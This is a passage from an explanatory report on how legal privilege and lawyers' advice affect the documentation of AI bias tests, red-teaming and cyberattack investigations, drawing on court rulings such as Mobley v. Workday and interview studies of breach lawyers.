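| Premera, a health insurer | Technology audits from 2013 and 2014 | Refused, 2019 | Premera ran such audits regularly, and counsel's supervision did not change their purpose |
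| Arby's, a restaurant chain | A technical consultant's communications with counsel before a breach | Granted, 2019 | Counsel hired the consultant solely to help analyse whether Arby's met a payment card security standard |

In these cases, judges considered what the technical experts did, not just what the contract said. The judge in the Clark Hill case said the firm had "papered the arrangement" using its attorneys. Premera and Arby's both involved lawyers in security work before any breach, but only Arby's kept the results secret. Premera needed its audits to run its systems, while the lawyer for Arby's needed technical help to answer a legal question.

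Target's approach shows that a company can keep its lawyers' investigation secret and still inform its engineers, who get their own findings from the business investigation. Running both investigations costs more, and the approach works only if the business investigation is a real one. A company short of money or time might run only the privileged investigation.

Courts are reluctant to protect reports that recommend repairs, because repairs serve a business purpose, though in 2021 a judge protected a report for the hotel company Marriott that included recommendations. A lawyer who wants the safest claim to privilege still has a reason to leave out the advice that engineers would find most useful.

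In more recent rulings, courts have considered parts of an investigation separately. In 2024, according to Morrison Foerster, a New Jersey court made Samsung hand over its investigators' slides and technical findings but let it withhold a memo containing its lawyers' impressions. In 2025, a Florida court held that reports prepared mainly to comply with regulations were not privileged. By that reasoning, a company would find it hard to withhold a bias audit it commissioned because a law required one.

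### The ruling on Workday's bias tests

When Eichen and colleagues wrote their article, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force and no court had ruled on privilege for AI red-teaming. They expected courts to protect tests that lawyers directed so they could advise on legal compliance, but offered no guarantees.

The first detailed ruling on AI bias tests came in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley says employers using it rejected him more than a hundred times, and he claims that its AI screening discriminates by race, age and disability. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's test data, arguing that any privilege covered only communications about the data. Workday replied that the data was also protected because its lawyers had selected it. Both positions appear in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for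 the Northern District of California in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler asked for further argument.

Beeler ruled in Workday's favour on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood quote the main reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*: Workday had shown more than "mere direction" by its attorneys, who had "curated the data", and the overall purpose was legal advice, not business use. Workday had also not submitted the data to a regulator. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the ruling also covers the testing code and results.

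The plaintiffs had cited *Upjohn* for the rule that facts are not privileged. Beeler accepted the rule but followed a 2004 Georgia case that distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. Those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. In *AI Governance*, Favro calls it striking that the court treated the data as more than underlying facts.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived privilege by publicising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that mentioning "the mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to waive it. An employer choosing software can therefore learn that Workday tests for bias without learning what the tests found. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, warns that Workday would risk losing the privilege if it used favourable results in its defence.

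Beeler did order Workday to hand over workforce records that it had prepared for federal agencies. Workday uses its own tools to hire, so the records could help show what it knew about demographic disparities. But she refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no contractual right to demand it from them. The plaintiffs must try to get the data from the customers, but some customers have told them to ask Workday.

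The ruling is hard to fully reconcile with the Premera ruling. Favro says Workday appears to test its products regularly, and regularity counted against Premera. Workday's case differed because its in-house counsel submitted a sworn statement describing the tests as a source of legal advice, and the company limited access to people who needed the results to give that advice. If the statement describes the programme accurately, product engineers could not freely use the results to improve the software. Workday may run other tests for its engineers, which the ruling would not protect.

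Houston Harbaugh reports that District Judge Rita Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned". Other courts may follow the ruling but do not have to, and another judge might want more than a company lawyer's description before accepting that a test had a legal purpose.

No court seems to have ruled on AI red-teaming itself, but two copyright disputes involved similar material. Favro reports that in one, a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs, treating it as a business document despite the claim that it reflected requests for legal advice. The other, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, concerned lawyers who had tested ChatGPT before suing on behalf of authors. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* explains that the court protected the lawyers' tests, except the prompts and outputs behind the results they cited in their complaint.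 A red team working for counsel could make a similar claim if a lawsuit was already likely, but not for an ordinary test before launch.

### The retailer's bias test, run three ways

Suppose first that the personnel department tests its hiring tool every quarter. The department uses the results to decide whether to keep the tool, and no lawyer needs them for advice. Its report on the results is an ordinary business record, and the retailer will have to hand it over if a rejected applicant sues, even if the department copied a lawyer when emailing it.

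Suppose instead that the retailer's outside counsel signs a contract with a testing company for the same quarterly test. The testing company sends its report to counsel, who forwards it to the personnel department. This test is probably unprotected too, because the retailer would have run it anyway, as Premera would have run its audits, and the new contract changes only who receives the report first. The test would not qualify for protection under *Mobley* either, because Beeler required more than a lawyer's direction.

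Now suppose counsel wants to know whether the retailer could lose a discrimination claim over the tool. Counsel chooses which jobs and applicants to compare, hires an expert to run the comparison, and uses the result in a memo advising whether to launch. Only the people who need that advice see it. A court would probably protect the expert's report, as courts did in *Mobley* and for Arby's. The court would not protect the applications or the tool's decisions, and the head of personnel might still have to say, if asked directly, whether women pass less often than men.

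That protection may weaken as people use the report. If it circulates among personnel staff as a guide to fixing the tool, it starts to resemble a business document. It is safer for the personnel department to run its own test for the repairs, but that creates the record the retailer may have hoped to avoid.

In the worked example about the cost of testing, fixing a known hazard cost $1 million, while leaving it alone cost an expected $600,000 if plaintiffs had no report and $4 million if they did. Leaving it alone is cheaper only if the chance of disclosure is below about 12%, since 0.88 × $600,000 plus 0.12 × $4 million is roughly $1 million. So even a fairly small doubt about whether the privilege will hold gives this company a financial reason to fix the hazard.

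The same company would not test under complete secrecy either, because testing would cost $50,000 plus 0.2 × $600,000, or $170,000, while staying ignorant would cost $120,000. The argument that privilege encourages testing therefore holds only if the company has another reason to want the answer, such as customers who ask for it or managers who don't want to discriminate.

### What employees type into chatbots

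The defendant in Rakoff's February 2026 ruling was Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out possible defences and later shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

Judge Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the documents Heppner had created with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use his conversations for training and disclose them to others, including regulators. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and sending them the documents afterwards did not make the documents privileged. Rakoff added that if counsel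 had directed the work, Claude might arguably have served as the lawyer's agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*.

Although Heppner was an individual facing criminal charges, most of this reasoning would apply to a deployer's staff. If the retailer's analyst pastes the pass rates into a public chatbot and asks whether the tool is illegal, the exchange is a hazard record that an applicant's lawyer can ask for. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026) observes that people are often more candid in prompts than in emails, and warns that an executive who enters a lawyer's advice into a public chatbot could waive privilege over it. A business account with stricter confidentiality terms would answer only part of Rakoff's objection, because the chatbot still would not be a lawyer.

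Courts have not settled the question. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which Morrison Foerster also describes, the court protected a woman's ChatGPT materials as work product because she was acting as her own lawyer in a suit against an employer. The court described AI platforms as "tools, not persons". A manager exploring a worrying test result before anyone has threatened to sue would struggle to use that argument.

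### Europe and England

US courts protect advice from in-house lawyers as well as outside firms, but EU competition law protects only advice from independent lawyers. *Akzo Nobel*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2010, concerned two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer that European Commission officials had copied during a search. The Court held that a lawyer employed by the client is not independent enough for the privilege to apply, even if a bar association enforces the lawyer's professional duties. The ruling applies to the Commission's competition investigations, and national rules govern most other cases. Morrison Foerster lists Austria, Italy and Sweden among the countries that generally do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A deployer there would have to take sensitive questions to an outside firm to keep the advice privileged.

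English law protects in-house advice but defines the client narrowly. According to WilmerHale's *Protecting Legal Professional Privilege in the Age of AI*, legal advice privilege covers only employees whom the company has expressly authorised to seek and receive legal advice on its behalf. A separate litigation privilege covers outside experts only if their work is mainly for a lawsuit that has begun or that the company reasonably expects. If the retailer were English, the analyst's report to its general counsel would probably not be privileged unless the retailer had given the analyst that authority. The expert's report to counsel before launch would probably not be privileged either, although counsel's advice memo to the retailer's managers would be.

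## What do lawyers tell AI deployers to write down?

Lawyers who publish advice on AI tell deployers to write down a lot, including which systems they use, what they tested and what they fixed. They also advise putting counsel in charge of tests that might turn out badly and showing the results to few people. But they still want companies to run the tests. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, calls auditing for bias a critical part of AI governance, and Eichen and colleagues write that responsible governance "cannot occur without" assessments such as red-teaming. If this advice makes companies less safe, it is probably by keeping results from people who could use them.

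Law firms publish such articles partly to win clients. Brenda Leong, who wrote the red-teaming article with Eichen, directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen. The article describes tests by outside counsel as the clearest way to obtain privilege, and ZwillGen advertises red-teaming on its web page *Artificial Intelligence*. According to that page, many clients use the firm's audits and red-teaming to show the public how well they manage AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with the article's advice to disclose little or nothing. A firm's private advice may be blunter than its articles, and clients may not follow either.

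### Tests that lawyers direct

Ogletree Deakins advises employers to start "every significant evaluation, audit, and testing effort" with counsel. The lawyers choose the questions, hire the experts and direct the work. Once the company has agreed on corrective actions, it prepares a separate, non-privileged summary for regulators or any legally required disclosure. The firm suggests that lawyers may want to keep managing the process after that, so that later analysis and repairs also stay privileged.

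Suppose two engineers at the retailer set the score below which its hiring tool rejects an applicant. To repair the tool, they need the finding, its likely cause and a proposed fix, all in writing so that they can check their work later. An audit of the kind Ogletree Deakins describes should produce this information. The firm wants auditors to examine score cutoffs and any data that stands in for sex or race, and it suggests fixes such as moving a cutoff.

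The lawyers get the privileged analysis and regulators get the summary, but the firm doesn't mention a report for the engineers. They might receive only an instruction to lower the cutoff from 70 to 60, without learning that the tool had been rejecting women. A year later, they could raise the cutoff again for an unrelated reason. However, the firm does put the IT department at the core of its governance programme, alongside legal and personnel staff, so a retailer that followed all of its advice might well show the engineers the full analysis.

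Eichen and colleagues recommend two separate red-teaming exercises, one for legal risks under counsel's direction and one for business purposes. They say different teams should run them, and a company that hires outside testers should use a different vendor for each. They model this on Target, which ran two investigations of the same data breach, but they suggest dividing the work by subject. The business team could test the system's performance while the legal team looks for problems such as discrimination. The company's engineers would then get a written report on the tool's accuracy, but the pass rates for men and women would be in the legal team's report.

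Eichen and colleagues would restrict the legal report to employees whose roles are "directly related to addressing the legal risks". They want the company to keep that group as small as possible, track who has the report and forbid readers to pass it on. An engineer assigned to repair the tool fits the description, but a cautious lawyer could limit access to legal and compliance staff.

The two pieces differ on how often to involve counsel. Eichen and colleagues warn that bringing lawyers into routine tests that raise no legal question can weaken a claim to privilege, so a company that took "every significant evaluation" literally might protect less than it expected. They also acknowledge that proper red-teaming produces extensive records, and that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to create them. They propose making these records privileged. If a company would otherwise have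 written nothing, this leaves its engineers no worse off and may give them a report to work from.

### Wording, telephone calls and prompts

Casper and colleagues quoted a passage about an engineer's email reporting a fault from FindLaw's *Safe Communication*, which is general guidance for companies and not about AI. *Safe Communication* blames the trouble that follows on the engineer's "lack of legal knowledge and misuse of legal vocabulary". Casper and colleagues cut the words about vocabulary, which makes the passage read more like a warning against reporting the fault at all.

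FindLaw's first recommendation would have supported them better. FindLaw tells companies to encourage phone calls or meetings instead of emails and texts when employees have "certain concerns about work products or activities". An analyst who thinks the hiring tool is screening out women has that kind of concern. If the analyst phones the head of personnel, the engineers may hear about the problem secondhand, but they will have no figures to work from.

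The rest of the guidance is milder. FindLaw tells employees to write accurately, to avoid admitting liability and to email only the people needed to solve the problem, which would still include the engineers who have to repair the fault. FindLaw also tells companies that receive a damaging document to address the issue it raises. Casper and colleagues omit this last instruction, which is the part of the guidance most likely to get the hiring tool repaired.

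Lawyers were giving such advice long before companies worried about AI. The law firm Weil (2012) recommended company-wide "document discipline" to prevent "speculative, inaccurate, or insensitive verbiage", and insisted that the aim was not to cover up problems. ACC Docket describes a company that planned worldwide training so that embarrassing exchanges "don't surface in litigation". Weil's stated aim was better writing, while the company wanted to keep evidence out of court, but employees could learn the same habits from either approach.

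A rule against speculation can damage safety work because many warnings begin as guesses. An engineer may suspect that a cutoff rejects too many women before anyone has counted the rejections. The rule does little harm if the engineer can still write "I suspect this, and here is how we could check", but the retailer may never run the check if the engineer has to wait for proof.

Some advice openly recommends vagueness. In its guidance on workplace incidents, ASIS International (2023), an association of security managers, warned against writing "Connor harassed Emma", because harassment is a legal conclusion. It suggested more "specifically vague" wording, such as that Connor's actions appear to violate company policy on a friendly workplace. The objection to the legal term is reasonable, but the replacement doesn't describe what Connor did. The retailer's equivalent would be "the tool may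 not fully reflect our commitment to inclusive hiring", which an engineer could not use to repair anything.

Morrison Foerster applies similar caution to what employees type into AI tools. The firm tells employers to train managers, personnel and compliance staff not to enter any prompt they would not want "read aloud in a deposition" (sworn questioning of a witness before trial). Its example is a manager who asks ChatGPT how to dismiss a pregnant employee without being sued. Even if the manager has legitimate grounds, the prompt could look like an attempt to hide discrimination. The firm doesn't direct this rule at engineers. If the retailer's engineers followed it anyway, they would have trouble using an AI assistant to find the fault, because they would have to type that the tool rejects more women.

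### What to keep, and for how long

Morrison Foerster advises employers to keep AI data for as long as employment and AI laws require, but not to store it indefinitely without need. It also recommends rules on when to turn off AI tools that record and transcribe meetings, particularly during discussions of legal strategy. Both recommendations are ordinary, but they can deprive engineers of information. Engineers can use old test logs to find out when a fault first appeared, and a meeting transcript may be the only written record of a spoken warning.

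Once a company expects a lawsuit, lawyers tell it to stop deleting relevant material. KJK's *Confidentiality, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026) tells corporate legal departments to find out which AI tools employees have used and to preserve the related files. It warns that free accounts often keep data for a shorter time than paid ones and make it harder to export. This advice is meant for litigation, but engineers also benefit if the files include the tool's old results.

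Much of the recent advice is to create records that companies don't yet have. Ogletree Deakins and Morrison Foerster both recommend an inventory of every AI tool in use. Morrison Foerster says an employer can't manage the risk of discovery without knowing where its data is. Ogletree Deakins also suggests using the inventory to plan audits and respond to incidents. From an inventory, the retailer's engineers can learn that the hiring tool exists and who is responsible for it, but not that it has a fault.

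Records of tests and repairs are more useful to deployers, and several legal publications recommend keeping them because of a Texas law known as TRAIGA. The law gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing. Business Law Today's *Texas Enters the AI Sandbox with TRAIGA* tells lawyers to have their clients create and maintain compliance records. National Law Review expects employers to face lower penalties if they can quickly suspend or adjust a faulty system and document the steps they took. Best Lawyers points out that the law doesn't require companies to keep records but lets the state's attorney general demand a system's performance figures and "known limitations". It concludes that a company with nothing documented has no defence and would have 60 days to prepare one.

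A company following this advice can't easily keep the fault out of its files, because a repair record makes little sense unless it describes what was wrong. The retailer's engineers should therefore get the finding and the fix in writing, though perhaps not the cause.

Speakers at a website privacy talk hosted by ACC Houston (2026), a local association of in-house lawyers, went further. They told companies to document what they found, what they fixed, and "what you chose not to fix and why". They also warned that a plaintiff's firm, regulator or reporter can run the same kind of scan on a company's website for pennies. Keeping a fault secret protects a company less when outsiders can find it themselves. Rejected applicants can't scan the retailer's hiring tool, so the retailer's lawyers have more reason to prefer a privileged audit.

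Ogletree Deakins tells employers to keep clear records showing that a tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and to conduct statistical analysis of bias through counsel. If the tool appears to disadvantage a group, the firm says the records should also cover less discriminatory alternatives. An employer that followed this advice selectively could still end up describing the tool's faults only in a closed file, while its engineers might see only the open file defending the tool.

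### Google's "Communicate with Care"

Antitrust lawsuits have revealed how Google trained its staff to communicate. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*, the company's "Communicate with Care" training required employees to add a lawyer to emails about sensitive issues so that the emails would be privileged. Google also told them to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", and metaphors about war or sport. From 2008, the company deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and it kept doing so after receiving notice to preserve evidence.

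404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes one version of Google's instructions, which told employees to put a lawyer in the "to" field, mark the email as privileged and "ask the lawyer a question". In a 2022 court filing, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that employees routinely asked for legal advice they didn't need. Edelman's *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, which is critical of the company's conduct, quotes training that called chat "better than email" because Google did not retain it.

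Google said its policy was to keep only useful data, and it compared chats to phone calls. The company has denied wrongdoing and said it provided millions of documents, according to PYMNTS.

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store. Judge James Donato found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant chats. The Verge's *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell the jury* (2023) gives the wording of his instruction, which was that jurors "may infer" the missing messages were unfavourable to Google. Legal Dive repeated a newspaper report of a stronger version, in which he told jurors to assume this. The jury found for Epic on every claim it considered, after a 15-day trial with hundreds of exhibits, so nobody can tell how much the missing chats mattered. Donato wrote in *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (U.S. District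 Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that Google employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed privilege to keep communications secret. He also described a "widespread understanding" that staff should discuss sensitive topics in ways that left no record.

Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the US government's case over Google's search business, wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to keep evidence from regulators and opponents in court. In his view, it had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". ABA Journal reports that Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged, then reviewed them and handed them over. Mehta ruled against Google on the main claim but did not sanction it for deleting chats, because sanctions would not have changed his decision. He added that Google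 might not avoid them next time.

These cases concerned competition rather than safety, and Google's methods would not all affect a safety problem in the same way. An engineer can repair a fault without using the words "market share", but when General Motors avoided "stall", its service bulletin lost the most useful word. Unnecessarily copying a lawyer on an email misleads a court, but the other recipients still read the warning. Deleting chats is the most worrying method for safety, because an engineer who joins the company a week later can't read them.

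### Careful wording, confidentiality and suppression

Most of this advice is ordinary care with words, lawful confidentiality, or suppression. Ordinary care makes a statement more accurate and keeps the finding. Lawful confidentiality limits who may read the finding, but the people who can repair the fault still receive it. Suppression leaves those people without a usable written account, or destroys or disguises evidence that a court is entitled to see. The retailer's lawyer might respond to the analyst's email in any of these ways.

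| What the lawyer advises | What the engineers have in writing | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Write "the tool passed 35% of women and 50% of men in a test on old applications; we don't yet know why" | The finding and its limits | Ordinary care |
| Have counsel direct an audit, and send it only to the head of personnel and the engineers | The finding, cause and proposed fix | Lawful confidentiality |
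| Keep the audit in the legal department and tell the engineers to lower the cutoff | An instruction, with no reason for it | Usually lawful, but close to suppression in its effect |
| Write "the tool may not fully reflect our commitment to inclusive hiring" | Nothing they can use | Suppression through wording |
| Telephone instead of emailing | Nothing | Suppression, though often legal before a lawsuit is likely |
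| Copy in a lawyer and add a question nobody needs answered | The finding | A false claim to privilege |
| Delete the email after a rejected applicant sues | Nothing | Suppression, and a court may punish it |

A telephone call is suppression if its purpose is to make sure that nobody ever writes the figures down. An analyst who phones the head of personnel because the launch is an hour away, and sends the figures afterwards, isn't suppressing them.

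Edits to a draft can be harder to classify. "Selection rates differ by sex and need further review" is accurate, but the engineers can't tell from it how large the gap is or which group is worse off. If counsel adds the two pass rates, the sentence becomes more useful to the engineers than the analyst's original, but also more useful to a rejected applicant's lawyer.

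## What happened when lawyers took charge of cyberattack investigations?

Schwarcz and colleagues asked lawyers about their work on cyberattacks against US companies and found that those who ran the investigations often told the technical investigators not to write a report. Many of the investigators thought this made it harder for the companies to repair their defences. This is the most direct evidence on how privilege changes safety work, although it comes from hacked companies, not AI deployers. Lawyers' published advice to AI deployers doesn't reveal what they tell a client whose system has just failed.

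The team held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same interviews, counts 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and 5 others, including regulators. The first 29 interviews were mostly about the business of cyber insurance. The researchers kept hearing that lawyers directed the technical work and could not explain this by economics alone, so they devoted the other 40 to legal advice.

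The second round included 23 lawyers, and the team coded their answers to 24 questions. The researchers began each interview with a common set of questions and followed up as they saw fit, for 30 to 60 minutes in all. Schwarcz and colleagues say they recorded none of the interviews, because recording made people uncomfortable, and relied on a dedicated note-taker. (Woods and colleagues say they recorded participants who agreed in writing.) The quotations may therefore be inexact, but the team sent participants a summary of the findings and had to make only minor corrections. The researchers interviewed no general counsel, because few specialise in cyberattacks.

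### Reports that nobody wrote

None of the 23 lawyers encouraged investigators to write a final report in every case, and about half told them not to write one as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups".

Many of the lawyers blamed the 2020 ruling against Capital One for the decline in written reports. One lawyer said that investigators had written reports in about 75% of their cases together before the ruling, but had written none in more than 75% of cases since. Another had received no reports since the ruling. These are individual recollections, but investigators, who work with many law firms, had also noticed the decline.

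Lawyers were less likely to want a written report when the findings were bad, so the attacks companies could have learned the most from were often the least likely to be documented. Several lawyers said they would probably not request a report if the company had very poor security, had responded negligently or was likely to be sued. They were more willing if the attackers had beaten strong defences. One lawyer commissioned full reports only when the attack had affected nobody outside the company, so that the company could check a year later that it had learned everything it could. Some made exceptions for companies whose regulators would want to see a report.

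Lawyers also shaped the reports they did allow. Nearly all said they drafted these jointly with the investigators, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to describe a particular server as vulnerable. Like "stall" in General Motors' service bulletin, "vulnerable" was a word that technical staff could use to work out where to look. Other lawyers accepted only a few slides or a timeline, or wrote their own memo summarising the findings.

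### From a missing report to a missing repair

The interviews suggest how a company can investigate a cyberattack without fixing what caused it. One lawyer told investigators to keep recommendations out of their report. The lawyer feared that if the report listed nine improvements, the client would adopt only three, a later attack would exploit one of the remaining gaps, and a plaintiff would then produce the list. Recommendations can also weaken a claim to legal privilege.

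The client then hears the advice by telephone or in a meeting, often from a lawyer with no technical training. Investigators said lawyers made mistakes or left things out, and compared this to the game of telephone. Some advice is impossible to give orally. One investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 internet addresses that a client might need to block or allow. The employee who hears the advice may also leave the company before anyone can carry it out.

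IT staff who know what to fix may still need money to do it, and investigators said a written recommendation from an outside expert helps them persuade senior managers to pay. One investigator described a client whose IT team already wanted a particular safeguard, so the investigators made it the top priority in their report. Without such a document, an IT director has to make the case alone, and nobody can check a year later which recommendations the company followed.

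Lawyers restricted investigations in other ways too, and Schwarcz and colleagues recorded both their reasons and other people's complaints.

| What lawyers did | Their reason | The cost that others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hired investigators who had never worked for the company | A court is more likely to see the work as legal, and the old security firm might play down its own failures | The newcomers have to learn the network while responding to the attack |
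| Joined calls and received copies of emails about anything important | It shows that counsel directs the work | Delays, during which evidence can disappear |
| Limited strategy discussions to a few decision-makers | It supports the claim that the work serves legal advice | Staff who know the systems best answer questions and then leave the call |
| Gave insurers only oral answers | Sharing documents might waive privilege | Insurers get confused accounts and can't tell which safeguards work |

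A company could avoid most of these problems by running separate legal and business investigations, as Target did. But none of the lawyers in the study ran two, mainly because they thought a second investigation was too expensive and wasn't needed to protect privilege. Target had a special reason to run two, because the payment card industry required an investigation whose results Target couldn't keep confidential. AI deployers might be just as reluctant to pay for the second red-teaming exercise that Eichen and colleagues recommend.

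### Security tests before an attack

Lawyers interfered less with the security tests that companies ran before an attack. While still conducting interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods warned in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (2022) that companies might avoid security audits because privilege rarely covers them. Most interviewees thought this danger was more theoretical than real, because the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk. One lawyer reasoned that a company was unlikely to be attacked through a weakness that an earlier test had identified. But a few others worried that some clients would test less.

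Some lawyers softened the results, however. One removed dramatic language and deadlines that seemed unrealistic. Another told the testers to leave their report as a draft when the result was terrible. A third said that security assessments were often "toned down" and that particularly negative ones never reached the client.

Woods and colleagues concluded that lawyers usually made only superficial changes to this work, except in rare and extreme cases. But the company most needed to know the results in those cases, so a few suppressed reports could do more damage than many edits to tone.

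### The lawyers' defence

Many lawyers said an oral briefing gave the client all the security advice it needed. According to Woods and colleagues, most lawyers did not believe that clients were less likely to act on spoken recommendations than written ones, though a sizeable minority did.

The lawyers also distrusted what investigators put in writing. They said some recommendations were boilerplate that the security firm had copied from earlier work, some told clients to do things they had already done, and others were marketing. One lawyer complained of assessments covered in red warnings, designed to frighten the client into buying more services. Early theories about an attack can also be wrong. After one breach, the chief executive decided that the attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before anyone compromised that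 machine.

These complaints are reasonable, and investigators have a financial interest in writing reports and selling repairs. But a lawyer who finds copied recommendations in a draft can remove them and keep the ones that fit the attack. The danger of early theories is a reason to wait for the evidence before writing a final report, but it doesn't explain why lawyers would forbid one after the investigation has ended.

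Some lawyers disagreed with their colleagues. Two said they told investigators to include recommendations in their final reports. One of them thought a judge would see the absence of any report or recommendations as "a transparent effort to hide information". The other said that oral reports "cover about 50%" and usually reach very few people, while clients want something to take back to the whole IT team. A third lawyer, who requested written reports more often than not, criticised opposing lawyers for refusing to share the technical traces of an attack, which other companies could use to detect the same attackers.

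### How insurers put lawyers in charge

Many hacked companies call a lawyer first because their insurer tells them to. Cyber insurance pays for technical investigators, legal advice and any later lawsuit. The policy gives the company a hotline number, and a law firm typically answers. That firm advises the company on which investigators to hire from the insurer's panel, a list of providers whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. By 2020, outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations by CrowdStrike, a large security company.

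Lawyers first took charge of investigations into stolen personal data. In the early 2000s, US states began requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen, and many of those people sued. In a 2015 study, the research firm Ponemon Institute put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it. Insurers therefore had good reason to bring in a lawyer early. They kept doing so for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, although those attacks led to fewer lawsuits.

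A few law firms dominate this work. Woods and colleagues found one firm on about 80% of the 24 insurer panels they examined. Four firms held 38% of all the relationships between law firms and insurers. A policyholder can use other firms if it arranges this before an attack, but most take the hotline's advice. Investigators depend on the law firms for future work. Many of these lawyers advertise themselves as breach coaches, and one investigator said, "For me the breach coach is the most important client."

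Interviewees called law firms "breach mills" if they handled thousands of attacks a year at low rates by following a fixed routine. Lawyers at firms that specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were the most likely to insist on no report. Larger firms with long-standing clients more often decided case by case whether to have one.

Forensic reports could help insurers learn which safeguards prevent attacks, but insurers also have reasons not to demand them. They pay if a plaintiff obtains a damaging report and wins, and they risk losing customers if they ask for too much. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims. An insurance employee said that most insurers would not know how to read one. Another, whose company lost heavily to ransomware in 2020, had rewritten its rules for accepting customers, and did so from personal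 understanding, "not from real data". A few insurers had begun to push back, and one had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over all such reports.

The secrecy probably saved less money than the lawyers assumed. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits reach discovery. The specialist firms mostly handled small attacks, which are less likely to lead to expensive litigation, yet they were the strictest. The researchers suggest that these firms may be protecting their own business, because a company has less need for a lawyer to run its investigation if secrecy doesn't matter. Ordinary caution could also explain the behaviour, since a client is more likely to blame its lawyer for a report that loses a case than for a repair that was never made.

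### Did the secrecy lead to more attacks?

Nobody has shown that the lack of a report made companies more vulnerable to later attacks. Woods and colleagues did not compare later attacks on companies that received reports with attacks on companies that did not. They relied on what participants told them, and they acknowledge that participants had an interest in not blaming their own profession. Their list of participants doesn't include the IT staff of hacked companies, who could have described what information they lacked.

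The sample also favours specialists, because the researchers looked for law firms on several insurers' panels. They interviewed lawyers from 70% of the firms on more than two panels. They heard similar advice from large firms outside that system, but they cannot establish from such interviews how common a practice is across the country.

Lawyers may not have been the only reason reports became rarer. Insurers had negotiated discounts of around 30% from investigators, who then earned less per case and had their own reason not to write reports. Still, the lawyers themselves cited the Capital One ruling. Woods, one of the researchers, also told The Stack, a technology news site, that the extreme approach is much less common in the UK, where lawsuits over data breaches matter less. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the explanation that fear of lawsuits drives the practice.

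Lawyers can also help a hacked company, because they know whom it must notify and can coordinate the response for a small business that has no plan of its own. Woods and colleagues therefore decline to say whether lawyers make the response better or worse overall. They conclude only that lawyers make it harder for companies to learn from an attack, and the interviews support this narrower claim well.

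### Could AI insurance repeat the pattern?

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that making companies pay for more of the harm their AI systems cause would do little to make the systems safer. Companies would buy insurance against the new liability. To reduce harm, insurers would have to find out which safeguards work, check which customers use them and charge those customers less.

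Cyber insurers mostly failed to base premiums on how well companies protected themselves. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. After an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They used questionnaires to ask, for example, whether a company encrypted its data, but could not tell whether it did so properly. Most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security had little prospect of paying less.

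An insurer that can't prevent attacks can still reduce what it pays for them by limiting lawsuits. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, cyber insurers did this by bringing in lawyers early to keep information out of court. Some of those lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards a company had in place during an attack, so insurers lacked the data they needed to recommend better ones. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers could likewise pay for lawyers or require symbolic safeguards. Both worked on the interview study, so their argument extends its findings to AI and is not separate evidence.

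*Managing AI Risks* (Wolff, 2026) predicts that insurance will work better for some AI risks than it has for cyberattacks. Self-driving car crashes, for example, are frequent and hard to hide, and nearly all of them lead to an insurance claim, so insurers could work out what causes them and require safer software.

A failure of the retailer's hiring tool has more in common with a cyberattack than with a car crash. Rejected applicants can't see how the tool treated other people, and the retailer may never have to report the failure. Experts disagree about which safeguards work for AI, as they did for cybersecurity. The retailer's lawyers would have the same reason as lawyers in cyberattack cases to fear that a plaintiff will obtain a written finding.

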